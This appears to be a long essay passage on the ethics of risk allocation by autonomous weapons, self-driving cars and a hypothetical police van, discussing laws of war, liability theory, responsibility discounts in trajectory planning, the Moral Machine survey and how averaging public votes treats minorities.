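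Walzer's model soldier is Frank Richards, whose job in the First World War was to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case there were civilians inside, although any Germans could then have come out shooting. Walzer regards taking this risk as ordinary good soldiering. Luban points out that such judgements depend on what we expect of soldiers. If we expect them to take risks for civilians, bombing from a safe distance shifts danger onto the innocent, but if we expect them to protect themselves, going in close is heroic.

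Kasher and Yadlin ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a terrorist's neighbour who chooses to stay. They hold the terrorists who hide among civilians mainly responsible for the danger. Their question is a fair challenge when the neighbour stays to guard his property, but not when the neighbour is a bedridden woman who cannot leave. Margalit and Walzer argue that the soldier is about to endanger her and she is not endangering him, which does not require her life to be worth more than his.

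They accept that states owe their own citizens more in other ways. Israel could risk soldiers to free hostages at Entebbe in Uganda without having to do the same for another country's citizens. In a later exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they added that the United States must provide health care for its own people but not for Afghans. Special duties to citizens are a good reason to rescue or provide for them first, but a much weaker reason to impose extra danger on somebody else. This seems to me the better side of the argument on nationality, but the guideline doesn't specify how much care is enough. A state that is careless with its own citizens could follow it and be equally careless with foreigners.

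A letter to The New York Review of Books noted that professional soldiers, like police officers, accept the risk of death as part of the job, but most Israeli soldiers are conscripts and have no such choice. This is a serious complaint against the state that drafted them, but it is less clear why foreign civilians, who did not choose the war either, should bear the risk instead.

### Distinction and proportionality in the laws of war

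The laws of war support Margalit and Walzer's position on nationality but don't settle how much risk soldiers must accept to protect civilians. Under the principle of distinction, soldiers may deliberately attack combatants but not civilians, unless those civilians take up arms. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

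*AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (Zając, 2023) divides the proportionality judgement into three steps: estimating the harm to civilians, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. The judgement depends on what the commander could expect before the attack, even if it turns out differently. No formula settles the last step, and reasonable people can disagree about close cases.

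The law also requires soldiers to do everything feasible to avoid harming civilians, but it doesn't define "feasible". Luban argues that soldiers' safety can count as a military advantage but cannot have unlimited weight, because an army could then flatten a whole district to protect one soldier. The law distinguishes people by status and conduct and does not divide civilians by nationality, so whether an attack is lawful would not change if two civilians exchanged passports.

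The philosopher Thomas Hurka takes a position between the two camps. He thinks a nation may prefer its own civilians to enemy civilians, but must give its soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equal weight. Zając applies this to an American captain who, under fire with two wounded men, launched missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and child. Hurka's rule permits the attack if the two men would otherwise have died, but would not permit it if two mothers and four children had been inside.

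### When no soldier is at risk

Suppose an army can attack a building in two ways. Sending soldiers in would kill two of them and one civilian on average, while shelling from a distance would kill six civilians and no soldiers. If everyone counts equally, the soldiers should go in. If each civilian counts for a fraction *w* of a soldier, the weighted death toll is 2 + *w* for going in and 6*w* for shelling, so the army should shell the building when *w* is below 0.4. Under a strict soldiers-first ranking, it should shell the building however many civilians are inside.

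Now suppose machines can go in instead and be just as careful. One civilian dies if they go in and six die if they don't, and no soldier dies either way. Giving foreign civilians' lives any weight above zero therefore favours going in. So does the strict ranking, because the soldiers fare equally well under both options. Even someone who accepts Kasher and Yadlin's whole list should therefore expect an army of machines to take much more care with foreign civilians.

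Some reasons to attack quickly remain. If rockets are hitting the state's towns, delay may kill citizens, who rank first. Soldiers elsewhere may also depend on the attack. Remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots out of danger, but with an autonomous weapon, someone must also decide how to weigh military gain against civilian deaths before the weapon encounters the people affected.

Machines may not be as careful as soldiers. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, judged that a machine could recognise a tank but could not accurately tell whether a person was a combatant. Better cameras would not fully solve this problem, because a farmer guarding his house with a rifle can look just like a fighter. A weapon that attacks only tanks avoids the problem, but it can still kill people nearby, and its programmers may be unable to predict when and where it will strike.

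Zając's proposals include keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians and having commanders judge proportionality before a planned strike. For conventional warfare, Zając adds a "price tag", the amount of civilian harm the army decides in advance it would accept for destroying each type of enemy equipment. Software can estimate the harm, a task Zając calls "physics, not ethics".

One advantage of a number is that outsiders could inspect it and argue about it. But it also has to stay valid until the attack, and a number set two days earlier may be wrong by then. Zając thinks commanders can sometimes make these judgements hours or days ahead, but also notes that a tank matters more when it blocks the road for a major offensive.

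The limit would also apply to each attack separately. With a limit of two deaths, a hundred attacks with 1.5 expected deaths each would all be acceptable, and together they would kill about 150 people. The limit alone also would not make the weapon choose an attack that kills nobody over one that kills two. An army could set the limit at two in one region and zero in another, which would bring back a ranking by nationality even though the software contains no information about anyone's nationality.

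### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report containing elements for a future agreement. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari writes that the report defines such a weapon by its capacity to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari thinks the wording may also cover sensors and software that merely could contribute to an attack.

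The International Committee of the Red Cross had welcomed the draft in August, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The text then became weaker. In *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, Yu (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that US and Russian diplomats removed a requirement to operate the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. That requirement might have helped people challenge a weapon that misidentified one group more often than another. Human Rights Watch still judged the final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

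The convention's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, the final day, the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its content and legal force undecided. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

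The conference therefore produced no binding rule on bias. The September definition doesn't address bias either, since it concerns what a weapon can do without an operator, and what the instrument will cover is still undecided. Either the United States or Russia could block a rule on bias within the convention, but other states could agree on one elsewhere without them. Existing law already gives some protection, because an army would violate the principle of distinction if it knowingly used a weapon that mistook civilians of one ethnic group for fighters.

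## Ranking by responsibility for the danger

Police trainers rank suspects last partly because suspects created the danger. Some philosophers generalize this reason, arguing that when someone has to be put at risk, whoever is responsible for the situation should bear more of the risk. Uniforms and nationality don't matter under this principle. An officer who recklessly caused a crash would lose some protection, while a suspect who had nothing to do with it would lose none.

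### Liability to harm

The principle relies on moral rather than legal liability. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, calls a person liable to be killed if, because of how she has acted, killing her would neither wrong her nor violate her rights. Unlike desert, liability gives no reason to kill someone when nobody needs to die.

On McMahan's account, a person is liable if she is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm to others and the action that created it lacked an objective justification, even if she is not to blame. His example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and veers towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may do so, because the driver chose to drive knowing that it carried a tiny risk to other people. By contrast, if a villain has rigged a man's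 phone so that pressing "send" will detonate a bomb, the man is not liable, because he could not have foreseen the danger and phoning people is not a risky activity.

Liability also comes in degrees. The careful driver's liability is low, and McMahan admits that the difference between him and the pedestrian is "of comparatively slight moral significance". McMahan thinks the driver should bear all the harm only because it can't be divided between them. If the pedestrian could save both their lives by accepting a minor injury, she might be obliged to do so.

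### Kauppinen's runners

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Antti Kauppinen (2020) extends this account from self-defence to traffic accidents. In his main case, three young men race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't brake in time. She can hit them or swerve onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Swerving would put one life at risk instead of three, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong, because the three men's recklessness forced the choice on her and Sven did nothing to bring it about.

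Kauppinen then changes one feature of the case. Three marathon runners, misled by the signs, take a wrong turn and jump over a barrier into traffic, believing with good reason that the road is closed. The danger and the numbers are the same as before, but the runners could not have known they were jumping into traffic. He thinks the driver should now swerve towards the lone pedestrian.

The difference comes from his conditions for responsibility. The person must have been able to know that her action created a non-negligible risk of such a situation, must have acted voluntarily, and must have been able to do something else without an unreasonable burden. Anyone who meets these conditions is liable if the risk can be shifted to her, and whoever controls the vehicle should normally shift it, ideally in proportion to her degree of liability. Other considerations, such as a parent's duty to his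 own child, can override this presumption.

Kauppinen defends the principle as a matter of fairness. The partygoers took a gamble and lost, whereas Sven would suffer from a gamble that other people took. One might reply that Sven also took a chance by walking beside a road. Kauppinen answers that although nothing is completely free of risk, we can still distinguish a choice that invites danger from one that doesn't. The distinction is clear enough in Sven's case but would be harder to apply to a cyclist who chooses a busy road over a quiet one.

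The argument also applies to people who have behaved well. Suppose Jerry's self-driving car malfunctions and must either hit a sunbather in a park or plunge into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose an activity that he knew could endanger others, so he is slightly liable, and the sunbather is not. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Kauppinen quotes, object that Jerry did nothing different from any other user and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that Jerry can be liable even if his bad luck frees him from blame. A driver might be permitted to save himself, but a programmer has no special duty to Jerry and should by default direct the risk towards him. Since Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking the sunbather's.

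A police officer in a driverless van is a harder case, because he may be on his way to help somebody. Kauppinen fully excuses a driver if only that driver can get a heart attack patient to hospital in time. McMahan doubts that a good reason for driving removes liability. He sees no principled distinction between an ambulance driver and someone taking a sick child to the doctor or a sick dog to the vet.

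### Three kinds of offender

The word "offender" can describe a man who cut the van's brake lines, a man who is jaywalking, or a man with an old conviction, but the argument from responsibility applies very differently to each.

It applies in full to the saboteur. He knew he was creating a danger, did it voluntarily and could easily have refrained. If the van can shift risk from the bystander to him, fairness is a good reason to do so.

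The case for shifting risk to the jaywalker is weaker and depends on what he did. If he stepped out suddenly and forced the van to swerve, he helped create the danger, though probably through carelessness. If the brakes had already failed, someone on a marked crossing would have faced the same danger, so his offence explains very little of it. Responsibility for a brake failure may lie mostly with a mechanic or a manufacturer. Neither is on the road, so the van can't shift any risk to them, but their absence doesn't make the jaywalker responsible.

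The man's old conviction is no reason for the van to treat him differently, because his crime did not cause the brakes to fail. McMahan considers whether past crimes could make people liable to be killed to stop unrelated threats. He imagines using one villain's body to block another villain's bullet, then asks whether it would matter if the first man had tried to kill someone only in the past, or was a murderer who had already served his sentence. He finds no principled limit on who could be liable if liability did not require responsibility for the actual threat, so he keeps causal responsibility as a condition. McMahan (2011), in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, also rejects the idea that what an attacker deserves may help justify harming him in self-defence.

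### A discount on a road user's risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes working software that takes road users' responsibility into account when it plans a car's path. The software generates many possible paths, estimates the risk to each road user on each path, and selects the path with the lowest score. One part of the score is the average risk across all road users. For this part, the software reduces each person's risk by a fraction *r*, which represents that person's responsibility. A risk *R* counts as (1 − *r*) × *R*, so it counts for half if *r* is 0.5.

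The fraction must stay below 1. At 1, the planner would ignore the responsible person's risk in this part of the cost, and above 1, it would lower the cost by endangering them. Geisslinger (2024) says in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that endangering them in this way would amount to punishment, which is not the aim.

The formula in the 2022 preprint does not work as printed. The text describes subtracting a responsibility term, but the equation subtracts the average-risk term from itself, leaving zero. The preprint's separate equation for the responsibility term also omits the division by the number of road users. With three road users, each person's risk has a weight of one third in the average, so without the division, any *r* above one third would make that person's weight negative and reward the planner for endangering them. Geisslinger's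 dissertation corrects both errors, and the (1 − *r*) rule above follows from the corrected formula.

To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area each road user could physically reach in a given time without breaking traffic rules. If a possible collision lies inside a cyclist's area, the planner assigns her no responsibility for it. If it lies outside, the planner assigns her some, because she could get there only by breaking a rule, if she could get there at all. The amount is meant to depend on the offence. Geisslinger thinks failing to signal should count for less than running a red light, but the values have not yet been set.

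Cars and trucks also receive a small *r* by default, however safely they are driven, because their mass and speed make them much more dangerous in traffic than pedestrians. Geisslinger and colleagues compare this to strict liability, under which a person can be responsible for harm without being at fault. Kauppinen similarly considers Jerry slightly liable just for using the car.

Nobody knows how well the responsibility term works, because Geisslinger and colleagues left it out of their 2,000 simulated scenarios. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the autonomous car, so a vehicle behind might slowly run into it when a real driver would have braked. Because only the autonomous car could act to avoid a crash, dividing responsibility would have made no sense. The dissertation left the term out for the same reason.

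### The discount in the police van

If the van minimises total risk after discounting the offender's share by *r*, it uses a weighted ranking in which his risk counts for 1 − *r*. The switching point, a weight of about 0.41, corresponds to a discount of about 59%. The van goes left below that discount and right above it. At the switching point, one percentage point of risk to the officer or the bystander counts as much as about 2.5 points to the offender.

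The discounts in the next table are invented, but they follow the order that the argument supports. The scores are in percentage points.

| The man in front of the van | Discount | Straight | Left | Right | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has an old conviction | 0% | 24 | 20 | 36 | Left |
| Is jaywalking | 20% | 22.4 | 19.4 | 30 | Left |
| Cut the brake lines | 75% | 18 | 17.75 | 13.5 | Right |

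Only the saboteur changes the van's course. If the officer is in the van and receives a default discount of 10%, the switching point falls only slightly, to about 58%. The full planner could switch at a different point, because its cost function also includes principles that the discount does not affect.

A discount can also lead to a different verdict from Kauppinen's. In the case of the three partygoers, suppose each would face the same risk as Sven. Hitting them scores three times (1 − *r*) and hitting Sven scores 1, so under the discount the truck should swerve into Sven unless *r* is above two thirds. With ten partygoers, *r* would have to be above 90%. For Kauppinen, the duty to shift risk takes priority over minimising harm. A discount lets enough reckless people outweigh one innocent person, and a designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

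### The pedestrian who is being chased

A woman who runs into the road to escape an attacker looks much like one who runs out carelessly. Kauppinen would excuse her because staying where she was would have exposed her to too much harm. The planner would find her outside the area she could legally reach and might discount her risk. Geisslinger and colleagues mention this case and reply that a car has limited information and will make some mistakes, but they don't consider this a reason to leave ethics out of its software. Geisslinger adds that a driver who swerves to avoid a car hidden from the autonomous vehicle's sensors may also look responsible, even though he reacted properly.

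That reply supports trying to build ethical software, but it doesn't show that this term improves it. If the planner often misclassifies fleeing or confused people as reckless, it may treat people less fairly than a planner that ignores responsibility. A designer could reduce this unfairness by scaling the discount by the vehicle's estimate of the probability that the person is responsible. If the van estimates a 60% probability that the man cut the brakes, a 75% discount shrinks to 45%, and the van goes left. The estimate would have to reach about 79% for the van to go right.

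Kauppinen thinks people have an advantage here because they can often recognise recklessness from subtle cues. His evidence about machines is old, from a time when test cars sometimes misread traffic lights. Better perception should help, but a camera may still detect a woman running and miss the person chasing her. He suggests having human drivers take over where collisions with people are likely, though he accepts that this would probably cause more accidents overall.

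### Death as the price of jaywalking

It seems grossly disproportionate for someone to die because they crossed in the wrong place. Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, was technically crossing illegally when she was hit in 2018, according to Streetsblog's *If Self-Driving Cars Can't Detect Jaywalkers They Shouldn't Be on the Roads* (2018). The crash exposed major faults in the car, and a rule that focused on her offence would have drawn attention away from them. Streetsblog also reports that some supporters of driverless cars wanted pedestrians to use crossings because the software recognises people there more easily. People who cross elsewhere may therefore already be at greater risk before any rule gives their safety less weight.

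Defenders of the discount can answer that it isn't a penalty and that it applies in proportion to responsibility, so a small offence should bring a small discount. With a 20% discount, the van still goes left and the jaywalker's risk stays at 3%.

This answer works when one person's safety competes with another's, but the planner also uses the discount in ordinary driving, where it weighs risk against speed and comfort. Considering only the average-risk part of the cost function, a 50% discount would require braking to remove twice as much risk from a jaywalker as from someone on a crossing to justify the same discomfort. Liability can't justify that difference, since nobody has to be harmed when a passenger could arrive a few seconds later. The discount should apply only when protecting one person would put another at greater risk.

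Geisslinger and colleagues give another reason for the discount. They suggest it may deter pedestrians who would run in front of autonomous cars because they know the cars will stop. But a pedestrian who does this is relying on the car to protect him, so he would be deterred only if he believed the car might not stop. A small discount he has never heard of would not make him believe that.

### Punishment without a trial

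Geisslinger concedes that people may see the discount as a kind of punishment. If it is one, a machine imposes it in a fraction of a second, without a hearing. The philosophical reply is that punishment harms someone because of what they did, even if nobody else is in danger, whereas the discount only affects who bears a risk that the van can't remove. If the van could stop safely, it would have no reason to hit the saboteur. Someone who kills an attacker in self-defence also acts without a trial.

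This answers the charge of punishment but not the complaint about procedure. A man whom the van wrongly identifies as the saboteur could die without a chance to correct the mistake. The software should therefore use only facts directly connected to the danger, such as a sensor record of someone tampering with the brakes. A police database would be a poor substitute, because it mostly records other matters and may be biased. Using a conviction would also come close to punishment, since it would add a risk of death to a sentence a court had already set.

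### Using responsibility only to break ties

A more cautious designer might minimise total risk and consider responsibility only when two options are otherwise equal. McMahan's example of the careful driver gives this idea some support, because a slight moral difference decides which of two people lives. This rule would also limit the harm from misjudging people, since exact ties are rare.

For the same reason, the rule would rarely take effect. The van's options score 24, 20 and 36 without a discount, so it would go left even if the man had cut the brakes and stayed to watch. The bystander would face a 15% chance of death, while the saboteur would face 3%. Tie-breaking would also send the truck into Sven to spare the three partygoers.

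The designer could treat totals within five points of each other as tied. Straight and left would then count as equal, and the van would go straight to put more of the risk on the saboteur. His chance of death would rise from 3% to 8%, but the combined risk to the officer and the bystander would fall by only one point, from 17 to 16. In a clear case of sabotage, a large discount protects the innocent much better. Tie-breaking better suits the case of a careless jaywalker, whose responsibility is slight and easy to misjudge.

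## Ranking by public preference

Experts disagree about whether role, nationality or responsibility should affect who bears a risk, so some researchers would consult the public. A city could ask its residents how much the safety of an officer, a bystander and an offender should count, and program its police vans accordingly. Someone would still have to measure these opinions and combine conflicting answers into one rule, and both steps affect whom the vans protect.

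### Why the public might decide

One reason to rank by public preference is legitimacy. A rule in a car's software may determine who lives, so the people exposed to it should have some say in it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Moral Machine experiment* that engineers and ethicists should not settle such rules alone. They add that, in practice, even a rule every ethicist endorsed would be useless if people refused to use driverless cars because of it. If these cars prevent most accidents, a rule that frightens buyers away could lead to far more deaths than it prevents in rare emergencies.

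Engineers also have no agreed moral theory to program. Evans and colleagues think utilitarianism, most duty-based theories and Rawls's theory of justice fit poorly with widely held moral attitudes. An engineer who programs one of them imposes a contested view on everyone else, whereas a vote gives each view some influence.

The argument from acceptance is weaker for police machines than for private cars. A family can decline to buy a car whose rules it dislikes, but pedestrians can't choose whether they encounter a police van, so the case for consulting them has to rest mainly on legitimacy.

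Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that facts about what people prefer cannot by themselves show what a machine ought to do. That inference would work if machines ought to copy human preferences, but Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people often cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery. Survey designers who leave race out of the questions, as Awad and colleagues did, are making an ethical choice that the public did not make.

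A defender of voting can reply that an election binds even those who think the result is a mistake, because the procedure was fair. But elected governments usually work within constitutional limits, and an online survey has few of an election's safeguards. The reply therefore supports letting the public choose only among rules that already respect everyone's basic rights.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website on which visitors decide whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes fail. Researchers launched it in June 2016, and their 2018 paper covers 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session presents 13 emergencies in which the car can stay on course or swerve. Either option kills one group of characters and spares the other, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

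The scenarios vary nine factors. Six describe the characters: their species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

Awad and colleagues measured each preference by its average marginal component effect. For age, this is how often visitors spared the younger group minus how often they spared the older group, in scenarios that set the two against each other. The software chose the other features at random, such as which group was in the car, so their influence averages out. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for some combinations appearing more often than others.

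Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people who were crossing legally and people of higher status and, less strongly, fit people, women and pedestrians. The effect for age was 0.49. Since visitors always spared exactly one group, they must have spared the younger one about 75% of the time and the older one about 25%. The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, or about 53% for staying and 47% for swerving.

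An average effect doesn't show how many people hold a view. The figure of 0.49 would result if every visitor spared the young about three times out of four, but also if 49% always spared them and the other 51% ignored age, and so spared them half the time. If a city adopted this ranking as the will of its residents, it might be overruling half of them.

Awad and colleagues also compared how often visitors spared each type of character with how often they spared an ordinary man or woman. Babies, girls, boys and pregnant women ranked highest, followed by doctors, then athletes and executives, then large people, homeless people and the elderly. Criminals ranked below dogs and above only cats. The main measure of social status compared homeless people with executives, and the researchers had added doctors and criminals mostly for variety.

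The differences behind the criminal's rank are smaller than the rank may suggest. Visitors spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult, and a lone cat 16 points less often, so the criminal's penalty was at most 16 points. The ranking also comes from separate comparisons with an adult, so it does not show that most visitors would save a dog rather than a criminal.

These results offer little guidance for the police van. Visitors knew nothing about the criminal's offence, and nothing connected it with the brake failure, so his low rank can't rest on responsibility for the danger. The characters included no police officers. Visitors also compared certain deaths, while the van must compare a 15% risk with a 30% one. Awad and colleagues admit that this certainty is unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. A programmer also can't infer from criminals'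 low rank whether the offender's weight should fall below 0.41, the point at which the van changes course.

### Whose preferences count

Preferences also differ between countries. Awad and colleagues analysed the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

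The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also showed strong preferences for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters gave similar weight to crossing legally and to being a pedestrian.

A manufacturer that followed local opinion would have to change its cars' rules at some borders. Spain belongs to the Western cluster and France to the Southern one, so a car crossing from Spain into France might have to give more weight to sparing children or executives. Using a single worldwide average would avoid this but would impose foreign preferences on people in countries that differ from it.

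In countries with a wider gap between rich and poor, people treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may influence both inequality and those preferences. Either way, a car that copied local opinion would tend to favour the rich most where they already have the greatest advantages.

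The visitors were not a representative sample. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the US answers to match census figures, most effects barely changed, but the preference for pedestrians did change. Reweighting works only if, for example, older women who visit such a website think like those who don't. Awad and colleagues say policymakers should not treat the data as decisive. They hoped the experiment would prompt governments to hold public consultations.

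### From votes to a decision procedure

Noothigattu and colleagues, who included several of the Moral Machine's creators, proposed a way to turn such votes into instructions for a car. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) describe the procedure in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* It represents each option as a list of features, such as the number of pedestrians who would die. Each voter has a weight for each feature, and an option's score for that voter is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. A computer looks for weights that give the options each voter chose higher scores than the options they rejected. It then averages the weights across all voters, and the car takes the option that scores highest with the averaged weights.

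Inferring someone's weights from 13 clicks is difficult. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that a voter usually picks the higher-scoring option. If the scores differ by *U*, the probability of picking that option is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*)), which is 50% when *U* is 0 and about 88% when *U* is 2. They also assume that people from the same group tend to have similar weights, so one person's answers help to estimate another's weights. They tested the method by using eight of each person's answers to predict the other five, and its accuracy improved as they added more people to the group.

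An example with two voters, Cora and Dan, shows how averaging works. Both give the officer's and the bystander's risk a weight of 1. Cora also gives the offender's risk a weight of 1, while Dan gives it 0.1. The scores below measure harm in percentage points, so the van chooses the option with the lowest score.

| Whose weights | Offender's weight | Straight | Left | Right | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
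| Cora | 1 | 24 | 20 | 36 | Left |
| Dan | 0.1 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 9 | Right |
| Average | 0.55 | 20.4 | 18.65 | 22.5 | Left |

The average weight is a compromise, but it leads to exactly the choice Cora wanted. If the risks were different, the same average could lead to the choice Dan wanted, so voters share influence across many emergencies rather than within each one.

Dan also has a reason to lie. If he reports a weight of −0.5, as though the offender's death were a benefit, the average falls to 0.25 and the van goes right. Cora can then report 1.5, which brings the average back to 0.5 and sends the van left again. A designer could limit the range of weights, but voters could still exaggerate within it.

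### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer and colleagues studied what happens when a majority and a minority disagree but the members of each group agree with one another. They treat each group's list of weights as an arrow. Doubling every weight changes no choices, so only the arrow's direction matters, and the angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. The groups agree about every case at 0 degrees, disagree about half at 90 degrees, and disagree about all of them at 180 degrees.

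Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population. The share of cases it wins equals the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. If the minority is a fraction *α* of the population and the groups' arrows are *φ* degrees apart, the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow is arctan(*α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*)). For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

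| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

A minority that differs slightly from the majority does fairly well, but it loses influence as the disagreement grows, and it is almost powerless once it disagrees about nearly everything. At 180 degrees it wins nothing, because its arrow shortens the majority's arrow without turning it.

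Strategic voting makes this worse. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average exactly match its own true preferences. Sometimes no stable outcome exists, because one group can always gain by changing its report. Whenever a stable outcome exists, the majority wins every disputed case. For a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists at any angle below about 155 degrees, which includes every row of the table. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group would not need to coordinate.

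Other ways of combining votes have drawbacks too. Taking the median of each weight would remove an individual's incentive to lie, but if there are two groups and the members of each agree, the median is always the majority's choice. Drawing one person at random and using that person's weights would give a 30% minority a 30% chance of deciding, and nobody would gain by lying. But economists have objected that this method leaves too much to chance, and it ignores everyone except the person drawn.

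The model is deliberately simple. Members of real groups disagree with each other, and real emergencies are not spread evenly over every combination of features, so the exact percentages would differ in practice. Feffer and colleagues argue that the underlying problems would remain, and recommend both better voting rules and discussion between people who disagree.

The minority in these proofs is the people who hold an uncommon opinion, and they may not be the people a ranking harms. Homeless people are a small part of any electorate and probably an even smaller part of a website's visitors. If everyone else ranks them low, no method that faithfully averages preferences will give them much protection, even if it is perfectly proportional.

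### What people choose when equality is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that a car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. In their main study, they randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between killing elderly people to save children and killing children to save elderly people. The other group could also choose to treat the lives equally.

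Adding equal treatment as a third option changed the results. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. When the choice was between children and elderly people, about 80% chose equal treatment. It was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Participants were randomly assigned to see the third option or not, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

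In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being tested. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9% rejected the one that considered personal features as well as factors such as the number of people at risk. This comparison is less informative because it combined age with sex and status, so someone who wanted to favour children but not executives had no suitable option.

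Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* that Bigman and Gray's main study used the word "kill" in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. Treating children and the elderly equally could also be described as killing them indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. The second study used more neutral wording, and support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions.

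In unpublished data from the Moral Machine, 585,531 users had adjusted sliders after finishing a session to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Users still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving, the most common answer was the midpoint. The results clearly reversed only for status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but chose equality on the slider.

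Each slider started at an estimate of the user's own preference, so some users may have stayed close to it. The pattern was similar among users who had moved the relevant slider, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since the starting point could still have influenced where they moved it.

The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both sets of results indicate that most people, when given the option to say so, don't want cars to rank others by sex, fitness or status. The teams disagree about age, where the answer seems to depend on how the question is asked. Both find considerable support for favouring people who obey the law, which might encourage a city to give the offender less weight. But the lawbreakers in the Moral Machine were crossing against a signal, so their offence was connected to the danger, and the finding doesn't show support for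 a rule about old convictions.

Averaging also works badly for people who want a feature ignored. Suppose 80% of voters give age a weight of zero and 20% favour the young. The average still favours the young slightly, so the car will spare the younger person whenever the options are otherwise equal. A city could avoid this by first holding a vote on which features the software may consider.

### How Ethical Valence Theory uses public opinion

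Evans and colleagues give public opinion a more limited role in their Ethical Valence Theory, the source of the valences and the "risk-averse altruist" described earlier. They want a car to be acceptable enough that people will trust it, without copying the worst human prejudices, so they separate what would happen to each person from how society ranks that person.

The car first estimates the strength of each person's claim, which depends on how badly a collision would hurt them. It then assigns each person a valence, which in the 2020 version is a place in a ranking. The example ranking has six places: young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. A moral profile determines how claims and valences combine. Under the risk-averse altruist profile, the car gives priority to the person with the highest valence, as long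 as the passengers' risk stays within the profile's limit. Under the "threshold egoist" profile, it protects the passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

Unlike the 2023 version, which multiplies harm by valence, this version uses valence to determine whose harm the car tries to minimise and estimated harm to determine which action achieves that. The level of harm also determines when the car switches to minimising the other side's harm. For vehicle occupants, a collision typically counts as severe if it carries at least a 10% chance of serious injury.

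Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian ranks highest, followed by the people in the other vehicle and then the car's own passengers.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruist | Threshold egoist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 metres per second (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
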